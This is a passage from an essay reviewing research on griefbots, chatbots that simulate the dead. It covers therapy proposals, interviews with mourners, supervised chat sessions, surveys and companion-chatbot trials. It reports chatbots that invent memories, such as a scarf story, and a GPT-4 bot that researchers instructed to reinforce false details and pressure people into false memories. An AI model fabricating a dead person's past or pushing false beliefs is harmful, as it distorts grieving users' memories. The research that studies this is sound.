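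The second proposal is to treat making a griefbot as a kind of art therapy. A man building a simulation of his mother has to decide how she joked, what she fussed about and which of her faults to include. Those decisions might help him even if he hardly talks to the bot. Current services would need to change for this to work, because they mostly offer a menu of ready-made traits. But Rebecca Nolan lost her inner conversations with her father, possibly because she made a bot of him.

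Much of the case for letting therapists use griefbots depends on supervision. A therapist can turn away patients who seem likely to forget that the conversation is fictional. Practitioners already advise against imagined conversations for people with severe traumatic stress, signs of delusion, or religious beliefs that would prevent them from treating the exchange as purely symbolic. A careful therapist might have hesitated to use a griefbot with Christi Angel for such reasons.

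But in the paper's own example, a therapist suggests that Eric, a man in his twenties, make a griefbot of his mother, talk to it over the coming week, and keep a journal to bring to the next session. Eric would be alone if the bot said something terrible. Shear's patients also do difficult exercises at home, but they listen to a recording of their own voice, so they and the therapist already know what it contains. The therapist also arranges to phone them on the first day.

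Hatherley and colleagues answer the objection that griefbots are an unnatural way to grieve by saying that antidepressants are unnatural too, and that a treatment should be judged by whether it works. They compare the risk of addiction to the same risk with some medicines, which doctors still use under regulation. On deception, they argue that an imagined conversation has to feel real to be useful. These are good reasons not to rule griefbots out in advance, but they aren't evidence that griefbots work. Hatherley and colleagues call for trials before any clinical use.

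A harder objection is that therapists may not need a griefbot. In deepfake therapy, a clinician speaks to the patient with the dead person's face and voice, so the clinician controls every word. Hatherley and colleagues respond that a griefbot can draw on the person's real messages and that the patient helps to create it. The second point supports their art-therapy proposal much more than the first one. For a single conversation about guilt, a therapist who can notice distress and change direction mid-sentence seems safer than a language model with more information about the family's past.

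### Virtual reality

Jang Ji-sung met her simulated daughter in front of a television crew. Francesco Fanti Rovetta and his co-author Valentini have proposed similar meetings in the clinic. According to Nautilus' *Should We Bring the Dead Back to Life?* (2025), Fanti Rovetta thinks many people with prolonged grief disorder (PGD) find the empty chair too difficult because they avoid memories of the person who died. A virtual figure would require less imagination and might overcome that resistance. *From virtual to real healing*, an overview of virtual reality for mourning, also describes imaginative techniques as a safe way for avoidant patients to interact with the dead.

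Fanti Rovetta and Valentini want people to meet simulations of the dead in virtual reality only under clinical supervision. Virtual reality makes people react to things they know are unreal, for example by dodging a ball in a game. A grieving person might likewise know about the death and still feel an overpowering urge to deny it. They could become attached to the figure, and in the worst case believe that the dead person is alive. Silvia Pizzoli, who studies grief and virtual reality at Pegaso University in Italy, is also worried, because the people a clinic would treat are already in severe pain and a meeting might disturb the natural process of grieving.

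Therapists already use virtual reality successfully for anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, but that success may not carry over to grief. A patient who is afraid of flying can sit in a virtual plane and learn that nothing terrible happens. A widow who meets her virtual husband might wrongly learn that he is still around. Such a meeting makes more sense for someone who can't bear to see the dead person's face, but in the photograph experiment by Eisma and his colleagues, many people with severe grief looked at the dead person for longer. For them, a virtual hospital room or an empty side of the bed might be more useful, because it would expose them to the loss.

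### What changes when a machine answers

When Maureen answers for Colin in therapy, she has to work out what he would have said, and she can do this again on her own a year later. A griefbot supplies the answer for her. It may give a kinder or more surprising answer than she could, as the Scientific American reporter's simulated father did, and that could help someone who can imagine only blame. But it may also leave her worse at imagining Colin's replies herself, so the same conversation could ease her guilt and weaken the inner bond that the therapy tries to strengthen.

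An imagined conversation in therapy takes up to 15 minutes, though some patients have more than one. If Maureen uses her griefbot for 40 minutes on five evenings a week, she talks to it for about 43 hours in three months, more than 170 times as long as a single 15-minute conversation. Shear's trials provide almost no evidence about the effects of that much conversation.

Shear's patients usually have the imagined conversation after ten sessions, and the Center for Prolonged Grief advises therapists to wait until the patient has made progress in accepting the death before starting work on memories. The conversation starts from the premise that the person has just died. The Center says that feeling the dead might reappear gives some respite but eventually adds to the longing. A griefbot that plays a living husband could strengthen that feeling every evening, though a sentence in its instructions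 could make it speak as someone who has died.

These two differences, unlimited use and a simulation that ignores the death, seem the most likely to make a helpful exercise harmful. Both could keep a person from doing what the rest of Shear's treatment involves, which is facing the loss, seeing other people and planning for a future without the person who died.

The absence of a clinician probably matters more for a user who becomes distressed than for the average user. A therapist who saw Maureen's distress jump from 40 to 90 could stop, talk it through and slow down the following week. When Angel got her frightening reply, she could ask only the program about it.

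Therapy also has a planned end. In the Center's example, the therapist brings this up when three sessions remain, asks how the patient feels about stopping, and helps them prepare for birthdays and anniversaries. Someone who wants to stop using a griefbot has to arrange all this alone, and may have to say goodbye to a simulation that replies.

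## Interviews with mourners who used chatbots, 2023 and 2026

Most griefbot users have no therapist to prepare them for the conversation or help them stop. Two research groups have interviewed people who talked to chatbots after a death.

### Ten mourners in 2023

For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, including Holly Prigerson and Robert Neimeyer, interviewed ten people who had used a chatbot while grieving. They advertised on Facebook and Reddit forums, and Jason Rohrer, who made Project December, and Eugenia Kuyda, who made Replika, helped them find participants. Nine were men, and eight came from the United States. The interviews lasted about an hour, and each participant received a £50 voucher.

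Only about half of the participants had simulated the dead person. Three used Project December, and a software engineer trained his own chatbot on his conversations with his father. A fifth participant used Replika partly as a friend and partly as a simulation of his half-sister. The other five used Replika characters as friends or, in two cases, as romantic partners. But people moved between these roles. One man, whose Replika counted as a friend in the study, had lost someone very close to him and wanted to "resurrect him for a little conversation".

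The participants had used their chatbots for anything from a week or two to five years. The three Project December users had spent about 3 to 11 hours talking to theirs, far less than the 43 hours Maureen would spend in three months.

Much of what people valued about the chatbots had little to do with imitating the dead. They could open the chatbot in the middle of the night, and they didn't have to worry that it would judge them or tire of the subject. A woman who had simulated her father used the bot when she was alone and looking for answers. She had supportive friends and relatives and found talking to them more effective, but she didn't want to annoy them by going over the same things again.

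For others, the imitation mattered. One man had never been close to his father and used the simulation to have the conversations they had missed. He was touched when it offered to pray for him, as his father would have done. The software engineer sometimes opened his bot on special days so that his daughter could talk to the grandfather she had never met. Afterwards she would ask him questions the bot couldn't answer.

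People who simulated the dead person were surprisingly tolerant of mistakes, which they attributed to that person's own imperfections, much as Barbeau did when Jessica's simulation got confused. Replika users complained more. One said that his chatbot forgot what they were discussing after two sentences, a complaint that is now dated because today's models remember far more. Another had relied on Replika after his stepfather died, but its replies later became strange and seemed angry, and he gave up on the friendship.

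Some participants said they became more sociable after using chatbots, which surprised the researchers, who had worried that chatbots would make mourners withdraw from other people. The clearest case is a widower who began a relationship with a Replika girlfriend 13 months after his wife died and had been with it for two and a half years. He said he had been close to suicide and believed that "she saved my life". He said the chatbot kept telling him he was a good person who should be doing things, and this gave him the confidence to visit his parents for coffee and then to eat in restaurants. He also made new friends.

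His story justifies measuring social contact in future studies, but it is weak evidence that griefbots make people more sociable. His chatbot didn't imitate his wife. The interviewers also asked participants directly whether the chatbot had made them more socially active, which encourages them to say yes. And when he said "now we can go to restaurants again", he may partly have been describing the end of pandemic restrictions.

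Xygkou and colleagues call their study exploratory and ask readers to treat the reported benefits of the chatbots with caution. Most of their participants wanted a human therapist for serious help with grief and saw the chatbot as a supplement.

### Twenty-six users in China

For *Remember You* (2026), Li and Lan of Fudan University in Shanghai interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for at least a month. They found the participants on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning.

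Few of these users had bought a specialised product. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance, alone or with other software. Others used DeepSeek, ChatGPT or Xingye, an app for talking to invented characters. Half the participants had used their griefbot for six months or less, and nine had used it for a year or more, the longest for two years.

Twenty of the participants were women, and all were between 17 and 40 years old. Thirteen simulated a grandparent and seven a parent. One simulated a boyfriend, but nobody simulated a spouse or child. The study therefore provides little evidence about the losses that most often lead to prolonged grief disorder.

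These users put a lot of work into their griefbots. One woman, identified as S17, told hers about her grandmother's warm memories, youthful regrets and illnesses, but left out anything that might shame the family. Another participant wrote a timeline of how she and her boyfriend met and fell in love. Some users corrected replies that sounded wrong. A 40-year-old woman told her simulated father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." A man whose simulated uncle forgot things decided that forgetfulness was normal at his uncle's age.

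Each correction moves the bot towards what the user wants to hear. This may make it more like the dead person, if the user remembers them well and wants an honest likeness, but it may also remove traits the user found difficult. The woman who corrected her father's manner said she would gradually forget his stubborn and stern side, because she didn't want him to become like that. Li and Lan call this idealisation and describe it as common.

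The online journalling study linked writing about the dead person's faults with milder grief. If that finding is right, a griefbot that leaves out those faults might worsen grief as well as being inaccurate. But people often think more kindly of the dead even without software, and the interviews can't show how much the griefbots added to this.

Most participants said the conversations comforted them. When one tried to tell a friend about her grandfather's death, the friend told her she had to move on. Another felt guilty because, while her grandmother was suffering, she had thought it might be better if her grandmother died. Talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven, and she said it helped even though she knew it wasn't real. Participant S17 compared hers to a crutch that could support her for a moment.

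Many also worried about relying on their griefbots too much. A man who had simulated a friend was afraid of getting emotionally invested in the chatbot and then being hurt again when something reminded him that it was only an AI. The griefbots' mistakes sometimes helped people keep their distance, because a reply that contradicted their memories made it harder to believe they were talking to the person who had died. Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes.

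Worrying about dependence on a griefbot doesn't show whether someone is dependent, because a worried user may have no trouble stopping and a dependent one may describe the habit as under control. Li and Lan asked people how often they used their griefbots and whether they had considered giving them up, but don't report how many had tried to cut down and failed.

### People who never reach the interview

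Rebecca Nolan spoke to the simulation of her father for about two hours, got upset and never went back. She could not have taken part in the Fudan study, which required at least a month of use. Xygkou and colleagues set no such minimum, but looked for participants mainly in places where chatbot enthusiasts gather. They found nobody who had failed to connect with a chatbot, and suggest that this was because they recruited existing users.

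Suppose 1,000 people try a griefbot and 400 stop within a month, 120 of them because it made them feel worse. Of the 600 who continue, 30 end up worse off. A researcher who interviews only the people who continued will find that 5% were harmed, although the rate among everyone who tried the griefbot is 15%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A griefbot company could help by contacting everyone who opened an account, including people who closed it after one evening.

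Recruitment can also make griefbots look worse than they are. Severely grieving people seem more likely to volunteer, and people who found a griefbot mildly pleasant may see no reason to spend an hour talking about it. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing who tries the technology, as Pinter and Brubaker (2026) did with 16 participants.

Small samples would be a problem even without these biases. If researchers picked ten users at random and found that none had been harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 26%, because at that rate a sample of ten would include no harmed users about one time in twenty. With 26 users, the limit is 11%. Neither study chose its participants at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

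### Feeling better afterwards

These studies had no comparison group of similar mourners who didn't use chatbots. That matters most for participants who started soon after the death. In the 2023 study, one man began two or three weeks after a co-worker died, another began six weeks after losing his friend, and the woman who simulated her father began two months after he died. A fourth participant was already using Replika when his stepfather died. Most people's grief eases a good deal in the year after a death, so all four could truthfully say they felt better after using a chatbot even if it had no effect.

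Mourners would also find it hard to tell whether a griefbot had helped them, because they know how they felt before and after using it but not how they would have felt without it. The waiting group in Franzen and Lenferink's trial improved over two weeks of waiting. If they had been given griefbots, many of them would probably have credited the bots with that improvement.

The passage of time is a less convincing explanation for the improvement reported by one of the Replika users, who had lost his brother 30 years earlier. He said professional help had brought little or no progress, but after 22 months with his chatbots the distress from painful memories was "gone completely". His account deserves a follow-up that measures grief. But people's memories of how bad they used to feel are unreliable, and people who have spent nearly two years on something have a reason to think it worked.

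Comparing light and heavy users within these samples wouldn't solve the problem, because of confounding by severity.

Interviews are much better at finding outcomes that nobody had thought to measure. No standard grief questionnaire covers whether a mourner has stopped talking to her friends for fear of boring them, whether she still knows which of her memories are her own, or whether a child is getting to know her dead grandfather through software.

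### The scarf

S17, a 29-year-old woman, had used Doubao to simulate her maternal grandmother for six months. When she showed the bot an old photograph, it replied that the day had been very windy. It said it had told her to wear her scarf, but she hadn't wanted to and had wrapped the scarf around her grandmother's neck instead.

S17 couldn't remember this. She wondered whether she had forgotten it, or "did the agent invent it?" The bot had no information about that day beyond what she had given it, so it almost certainly made the story up. But the story was plausible, and the person who might have known whether it was true was dead.

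When Nolan's simulated father described a camping trip, she knew it had never happened. S17 was unsure whether the story about the scarf was true. Someone else might have believed it and, a year later, told an interviewer it was one of her favourite memories, and the interviewer would have had no reason to doubt her. Interviews can therefore find people who suspect that a memory is false, but they miss people who fully believe it.

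Li and Lan argue that conversations first strengthen certain memories, then users idealise the dead person, and later invented memories blend with real ones. One participant said that vague memories of her grandmother had become stronger since she began using a griefbot. But the researchers had no record of what anyone remembered before, so they couldn't observe this sequence. They also asked people whether the AI had "subtly influenced" their memories, a question that could lead someone to notice a change or to imagine one.

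Studies should measure memory separately from grief because memory can become less accurate while grief eases. Maureen might feel less lonely, sleep well and score 20 on the PG-13-R while remembering Colin as gentler than he was and recalling things he never said. Some people would accept that, and a false memory of a scarf does little damage. It would be more serious if she came to believe that Colin had approved of selling the house, or had forgiven a brother he never forgave, because that belief would affect the rest of the family too.

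### Mnemonic distortion

"Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", by the University of Oxford philosopher Helena Ward, appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* in November 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), Ward defines mnemonic distortion as a harm in which a simulation's misrepresentations of a dead person become part of the user's memory of them.

Ward concedes that memories change without chatbots too. A sister's version of a family holiday can change how someone remembers their father, and so can imagining what he would have said. She argues that griefbots carry a distinctive risk because the user didn't create the new material and can't easily check it. A reply might repeat something the dead man wrote, extend his opinions to a new subject or invent an event, and all three appear in the same window and voice. Ward calls this "boundary conflation".

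Ward compares using a griefbot to reading a biography of an author you know well. Most of the book matches what you know, so you trust the parts that are new to you. If some of those parts are invented and not marked as such, you will accept them too. A griefbot that gets a husband's jokes right gives his widow a similar reason to believe its account of his childhood. Ward adds that people overestimate the accuracy of language models and tend to trust a source more when it responds to them. Grief can also impair thinking.

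Ward doesn't accept the reply that many users are protected because they want to feel close to someone and aren't looking for information. A simulation, unlike a photograph, produces new claims about what the dead person would have thought. If a man asks his simulated father about today's news, he comes away with an idea of what his father would have thought of it, whatever he wanted from the conversation.

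Like a chatbot, an uncle who embellishes family stories tells true and false ones in the same voice. But he usually witnessed the events, other relatives can contradict him, and he isn't available for forty minutes every evening. Ward's argument makes distortion likely enough to be worth testing for, but it isn't evidence of how often distortion happens or how much of it lasts.

She also says that the risk depends on design. For example, a griefbot could mark which replies came from real messages, or refuse to describe events that aren't in its source material. However, constant labels would interrupt the pretence that many users enjoy.

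### Experiments on false memories

Researchers have tested whether chatbots can give people false memories, though not with griefbots. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. One group took the memory test without being questioned first. The other three answered 25 questions about the video, five of which contained a false detail. One of these mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

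One of these groups answered the questions in a written survey, and another answered a chatbot with a fixed script. The last group talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to reinforce the false details. If someone agreed that there had been a car, the chatbot praised the answer and added that the camera had probably filmed it. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that their answer didn't match the records. That participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

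The table shows how many of the five false details people remembered as real, on average.

| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that reinforced false details | 36.4% | 36.8% |

At first, people who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as people who had not been questioned. A week later, they had less than twice as many. The gap narrowed because the group that had not been questioned now had more false memories, perhaps because the memory test had mentioned the false details. The chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories than the other group.

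A later experiment separated the effect of chatting from the effect of misinformation. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article and then discuss it with a chatbot, read an AI-written summary of it, or do neither. Some of the chatbots and summaries were accurate, and others mixed in false points. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and recalled the fewest true points of any group. False information therefore seems to harm memory more in a conversation than in a written summary.

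Griefbots with video might have a stronger effect. In another experiment, described by the MIT Media Lab, people looked at images and later saw either the same images again or altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from edited images had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again.

These experiments show that a chatbot can plant false memories within minutes, but they don't measure how often griefbots do so. The researchers chose the false details and told the chatbot to push them, whereas a griefbot invents details only as a by-product of keeping the conversation going. The participants had also just seen a stranger's crime or read an article that meant nothing to them. A widow's decades of knowledge about her husband should help her reject many errors. But she also wants to believe the bot, uses it for months, and has no video to check it against.

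Older research without chatbots suggests that personal memories are vulnerable too. In one experiment, psychologists persuaded about a quarter of participants that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. In a larger replication, the share was 35%. Chan and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of eight such studies with 423 people, in which 30.4% formed a false memory. The share was 46.1% when researchers included personal information in the suggestion, asked people to imagine the event and did not show them a photograph of it. A text griefbot that talks about a family holiday can easily meet all three conditions.

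### How to test a griefbot's effect on memory

Researchers could test this by recording what people remember before they first use a griefbot. Maureen might answer thirty questions about Colin on tape, such as what happened on their honeymoon, how he took bad news and what annoyed her about him. She would also say how sure she was of each answer. Her daughter would answer the same questions separately, before Maureen could pass on any of the bot's stories.

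Three months later, Maureen would answer the questions again. With her permission, the researchers would also search the chat logs for claims about the past that were in neither her first recording nor the messages used to build the bot. They would mix these claims with equally plausible details the bot had never mentioned, and ask her which ones she remembered.

Suppose she says she remembers 6 of 20 details from the bot and 2 of the 20 others. The difference of four suggests that the bot gave her some new memories, although one or two could be real events that it guessed correctly and reminded her of. Old photographs, diaries or her daughter's account might settle some of those cases. Her daughter couldn't settle all of them, because relatives also forget things and weren't present for everything.

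The study would also need people who didn't use a griefbot. In the robbery experiment, false memories almost doubled in a week among people nobody had deliberately misled, so some change in Maureen's answers would be normal. The best comparison might be widows who spend as much time rereading old messages. If both groups mentioned fewer of their husbands' faults after three months, grief or nostalgia could explain the change. If the number of faults mentioned fell much more among the griefbot users, the bot would be a likelier cause, especially if the researchers had assigned the bots at random.

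Making the first recording might protect Maureen's memories by fixing them in her mind, and the study would then underestimate the distortion in ordinary users. The second set of questions could lead it to overestimate the distortion, because asking about an invented event can make the event more familiar. The researchers should therefore tell her at the end which details came from the bot or from them, and give her a copy of the first recording.

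## The 2026 Colorado chat sessions and surveys of willingness to use griefbots

For *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder, including Anthony Pinter and Jed Brubaker, recruited 16 bereaved people and gave each a griefbot to try. The study therefore included people who give up after one conversation, whom interviews with existing users tend to miss. In its article *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, the university called the results the first scientific glimpse of how people use such systems, although Li and Lan had posted their interviews with 26 users three months earlier. The Colorado study added a record of the conversations themselves.

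### Two versions of the same dead person

The researchers recruited participants through social media and referrals from earlier participants. All of them had lost a close relative or friend and were willing to talk to an AI system based on that person. Before the session, they wrote a short description of the dead person's character and way of talking. The bots used only this description and a few remarks from the start of the session, with no old messages.

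Each session took place on Zoom and lasted about an hour. One researcher stayed on camera. Another, the operator, said hello, then turned off their own camera and ran the bots. When a participant typed a message, the operator copied it into ChatGPT, checked the reply from GPT-4 (a model now several generations old) and pasted it into the Zoom chat. This took 60 to 90 seconds on average, so a 20-minute conversation could include at most about 20 replies. The operator edited the replies lightly and seldom asked for a new one.

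Participants talked to two bots for about 20 minutes each, in random order. The "reincarnation" bot spoke as the dead person and might type, "I remember when we went to the beach together." The "representation" bot spoke about the dead person, like a family archivist, and might type, "She loved going to the beach with you." The researchers then interviewed participants about both.

### What people liked and what they feared

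Participants generally preferred the bot that spoke as the dead person. A 32-year-old woman said it felt like "getting the closure I needed so bad". A 50-year-old woman remembered that her grandmother had promised to visit her after dying, and she thanked the bot for keeping the promise and asked it to come again.

CU Boulder overstates the preference by describing it as "across the board". A woman who had lost her mother preferred the third-person bot because the other one was "almost too real". Another woman found the third-person bot more like her grandmother, who used to talk without waiting for her to answer.

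The difference between the versions also mattered less than the researchers had expected, because several people spoke to the archivist as if it were the dead person. One man called it "Grandpa" and asked it for advice. When it answered in the third person, he adjusted and said it sounded like his grandfather. Nobody spoke to the other version as if it were an archivist. A company therefore can't rely on third-person wording to keep customers at a safe distance from a simulation.

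Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was true. One man almost ended his session because his simulated stepfather called him "champ", a word his real stepfather would never have used. The 50-year-old woman said her grandmother would have called her "mija" but would not have used the bot's other Spanish endearments. The woman who spoke of closure still complained that the replies were long and dry, more like emails than texts.

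Manning and colleagues treat this mainly as advice for designers, but it also bears on false memories. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known. A bot working from a short description must have invented many of its answers. People who can't check an answer, and don't much care if it's accurate, seem especially likely to form the distorted memories that Helena Ward warns about. The researchers didn't test what anyone believed afterwards.

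Many participants worried about the effects of longer use, more often on someone else than on themselves. One man wondered whether he would like the person he'd become after months of it. One woman found her own conversation deeply meaningful but feared for her brother, who was still asking months after the death, "How could she do this to me?" She thought he could become addicted to looking for an answer, and that no answer would ever be enough. According to CU Boulder, all 16 participants said they would use the technology again, and almost all were afraid of what it might do to grieving relatives.

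These fears may be exaggerated, since people often think others are more easily influenced than they themselves are. But participants may have been right that their relatives were at greater risk. Someone who volunteers to spend an hour with a simulation of their grandmother, and says beforehand that they feel ready, could well be coping better than a brother who is still asking why she died.

### Who took part

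The participants' losses, sorted by relationship, were as follows.

| Person who died | Participants | Years since the death |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 10 | Under 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 10, over 20 |
| Parent or stepparent | 3 | 5, 9, over 20 |
| Friend or family friend | 2 | 2, 20 |
| Brother | 1 | Under 1 |

None of the 16 participants had lost a partner or a child, the losses most likely to lead to prolonged grief disorder (PGD). Only two of the deaths had happened within the past year, and the median was five years earlier. One 32-year-old man had lost his grandfather as a child, more than 20 years earlier. The researchers didn't measure how severe anyone's grief was. If PGD was as common among the participants as in representative samples of bereaved adults, the expected number of cases would be less than one.

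So we can learn little from these sessions about someone like Maureen, who lost her husband fourteen months ago. We also can't easily match reactions to losses, because the paper is inconsistent about who died. The participant table lists a grandmother for the woman who spoke of closure, but the text refers to her mother in one place and her sister in another. CU Boulder says it was her grandmother, while Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One* says it was her mother.

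### What the sessions can show

The random order makes the comparison between the two bots reasonably fair. If everyone had met the archivist first, people might have preferred the other bot because they had got used to the set-up. Each person also judged both versions of the same relationship, so differences between families can't explain the preference. The study is decent evidence that most people similar to these participants find a first-person griefbot more vivid.

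But every session included a bot, so nobody can say how much of the comfort came from the bots. Participants also spent an hour with researchers who were interested in the person they had lost, which may be comforting in itself, as it may have been for Joshua Barbeau when he talked to Jason Fagone. For comparison, the researchers could have had people spend another 20 minutes looking through photographs or writing a letter, with the same facilitator present.

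The sessions also had no grief scale and no follow-up, so it is unknown whether the woman who felt closure still felt it a month later, or missed her grandmother as much as before by the next day. According to the full headline in Smithsonian magazine, the technology can provide "comfort and closure". The sessions support the claim about comfort, at least while people were chatting, but the only evidence for closure is what people said within an hour of meeting the bot.

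The safeguards were justified, but they also make the study a weak test for harm, because they removed most of the conditions in which a griefbot seems likely to do damage. A researcher read every reply before the participant saw it, another was there to help, and the conversation soon ended. Christi Angel had none of this protection when her simulation told her it was in hell. Jack Manning, the first author, lost his sister when he was 11. He told the university that he finds it very scary to imagine himself at that age with ChatGPT answering as his sister, late at night and unsupervised.

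The researchers recruited only people who were willing to try the technology, which makes it less impressive that all 16 wanted to use it again. Even if the sample had been random, this result would be compatible with up to 17% of people not wanting to use it again. Rebecca Nolan, for example, hasn't returned to the simulation of her father.

### What the researchers plan next

Manning and colleagues call for studies of repeated use, bots that run without an operator, and families that disagree about whether a simulation should exist. CU Boulder reports that the laboratory has begun its next studies, one of them with mental health professionals. According to The Debrief's *AI ‘Ghosts’ Offer New Opportunities for Conversations with Deceased Loved Ones*, the next phase will examine the psychological risks and benefits of prolonged use. Studying prolonged use would fill the largest gap in the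 first study if the researchers measure grief and include people who don't get a bot.

Dylan Doyle, a co-author who has since moved to Northwestern University, is interviewing therapists, grief counsellors and other clinicians. He told the local news site Bucket List Community News that he sees "genuine therapeutic potential" but isn't sure yet that it outweighs the harm. Some of the clinicians worry about continuing bonds. They think keeping a loving memory of someone is good, but that talking to an AI could make grief harder for some people to process. Doyle compares a griefbot to letter writing, which can help people who have proper guidance.

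Clinicians can suggest which harms to look for and which patients to protect, but they are less able to judge how common those harms are because they mostly see people who are struggling. A mourner who chats with a simulation for a month and then loses interest is unlikely to mention it to a therapist. Probably few clinicians have treated many griefbot users so far, so much of what they tell Doyle will likely be predictions based on other patients.

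### Asking people who have never used one

Surveys can reach far more people than chat sessions, but most respondents have never used a griefbot. In *The digital afterlife*, published in June 2026, Moriuchi, Hollebeek and colleagues surveyed two groups of bereaved American adults, one of 197 and one of 200. Everyone watched the same two-minute video of a mother meeting her simulated daughter in virtual reality, then rated the technology and their intention to use it. The video's description matches Jang Ji-sung's meeting in the South Korean documentary.

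On average, participants in both groups leaned against using a griefbot. Mean intention was 3.16 in the first group and 2.82 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. But opinions varied a lot, and some people might have answered differently about a text chatbot. For example, a widower who would hate to see his wife as an animated figure might be happy to send her a message.

The questions on intention also mix willingness with expected benefit. One is whether people are willing to use the technology because they believe it will help them overcome their grief. Someone who would try it out of curiosity, or would find it irresistible but bad for them, cannot answer this well. The attitude questions are about whether the technology is helpful, useful and valuable. The two scales therefore partly measure the same thing, so it is unsurprising that attitude and intention were closely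 correlated (0.69 in the first group and 0.70 in the second).

From the first survey, Moriuchi and colleagues infer a "window of adoption receptivity" of about seven or eight years after a death. During that period, people with stronger continuing bonds were more willing to use the technology, and afterwards the link faded. But 71.5% of the respondents had been bereaved within the past six years, so few had been bereaved for more than eight. The second survey can't be used to check this result because everyone in it had been bereaved for about four years or less. If anything, that more recently bereaved group was slightly less willing to use the technology, though the difference could easily be chance.

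Moriuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured neither use nor therapeutic outcomes. Yet they suggest that companies market to people in the active phases of "attachment hunger" and develop immersive products that demand a lot of thought and emotion. This advice is risky without evidence on outcomes, because those phases include the first months after a death, when Mary-Frances O'Connor thinks people are especially vulnerable.

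The public is sceptical too. Willful, a Canadian company that sells online estate planning, asked people whether they would want their partner's memories and personality turned into an AI chatbot after the partner died. CTV News reports that 75% of Canadians said no. Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one* reports that 76% of people in Ontario said no and 6% said they would want to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one.

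Most people answering such a question presumably have a living partner or none, so they have to guess how they would feel if widowed. Some who said no might change their minds in the first month after a partner's death, while others who said yes might find that they can't bear to open the app.

People may also object for reasons unrelated to grief. Neuroscience News describes an experiment by Iwasaki in which American adults read about a woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash, after which a company offers to recreate her digitally. The recreation was acceptable to 58% of respondents when she had agreed to it before her death, compared with 3% when she had refused. Her friends' grief could be just as severe in both cases, and a simulation might help them just as much, so respondents were judging whether it was right to make one.

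Age could also affect willingness to use griefbots, but the results are mixed. CTV News reports that Canadians aged about 46 to 61 were slightly more likely than others to want one. Manning and colleagues cite *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of bereaved relatives of cancer patients, as evidence that older people are more likely to resist the technology on ethical grounds.

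### A 97% success rate

Empathy, a company that offers AI-based support after a death, surveyed more than 6,000 bereaved adults. In *Grief in the Age of AI*, it reported that nearly one in four AI users had turned to AI during bereavement, and that 97% of those said it had a positive impact. A reader who compares this with the Canadian survey might conclude that people dislike griefbots until they try one.

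But Empathy's 97% figure covers any use of AI in bereavement, including practical guidance. It would include a man who asked ChatGPT how to close his mother's bank account and got a clear answer. Simulations of the dead may account for very little of the figure. In the same survey, 56% of respondents were comfortable with AI handling practical tasks such as paperwork, but only 23% with it recreating a loved one's voice.

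Suppose that 100 people use AI after a death. Ninety want help with forms, funeral arrangements or a eulogy, and all of them are pleased with the help. The other ten use a griefbot, which pleases seven of them and makes three feel worse. The company can truthfully report that 97% had a positive experience, although the griefbot harmed 30% of its users. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the published figure.

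Even a survey of only griefbot users would have the same problems as the interviews. A reported "positive impact" could also mean anything from a few pleasant minutes to recovery from grief.

### Liking a griefbot, going back to it and getting better

In the Colorado study, people liked the sessions and said they would use the technology again. These answers don't show whether griefbots help, because someone can like the sessions or want to use the technology again without benefiting, and someone who benefits may feel neither way.

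A treatment for grief can be unpleasant and still work. Many of Katherine Shear's patients would presumably rate their daily recording about the death low for enjoyment, yet her treatment as a whole did well in trials. Similarly, a griefbot conversation might help someone even if it leaves them in tears, and enjoyable conversations every evening might keep them from getting used to the death.

Wanting to go back is even harder to interpret. If a griefbot works by settling unfinished business, a person who has said what they needed to say may have little reason to return. Jang Ji-sung's single meeting ended with a goodbye. The request by the woman who asked her simulated grandmother to come again could mean that she has found a lasting source of comfort or something she will struggle to give up.

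People can also go back to something they no longer enjoy. The brother in the Colorado study might open a griefbot every night to ask the same question and feel worse each time, but a company would count him as a loyal customer. For this reason, trials of companion chatbots have measured how much people like using a chatbot separately from how much they want to use it.

Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour. The Colorado researchers could have offered everyone a second session a month later and counted who came, but attendance would still have measured demand rather than whether anyone's grief had eased.

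## Companion chatbots: randomised trials and the effects of losing one

No one appears to have randomly assigned mourners to talk to a griefbot for weeks, but several research groups have run similar trials with companion chatbots and ordinary adults. They measured loneliness, contact with other people and how attached participants became to the chatbot. None recruited people because they were bereaved, so the trials give no direct evidence about grief. But they show how long the comfort of talking to a friendly chatbot lasts, and whether people still want it as the novelty fades.

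### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues asked people to spend 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot called Jessie, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Before and afterwards, everyone answered three questions about loneliness, which gave a score out of 100. Loneliness fell by about seven points in people who talked to Jessie and by about the same in people who talked to a human. It rose by five points in those who did nothing. The human partners were strangers who had signed up for the same paid study, so the result doesn't show that Jessie was as good as a friend. The groups were also small, with 37 to 58 people in each.

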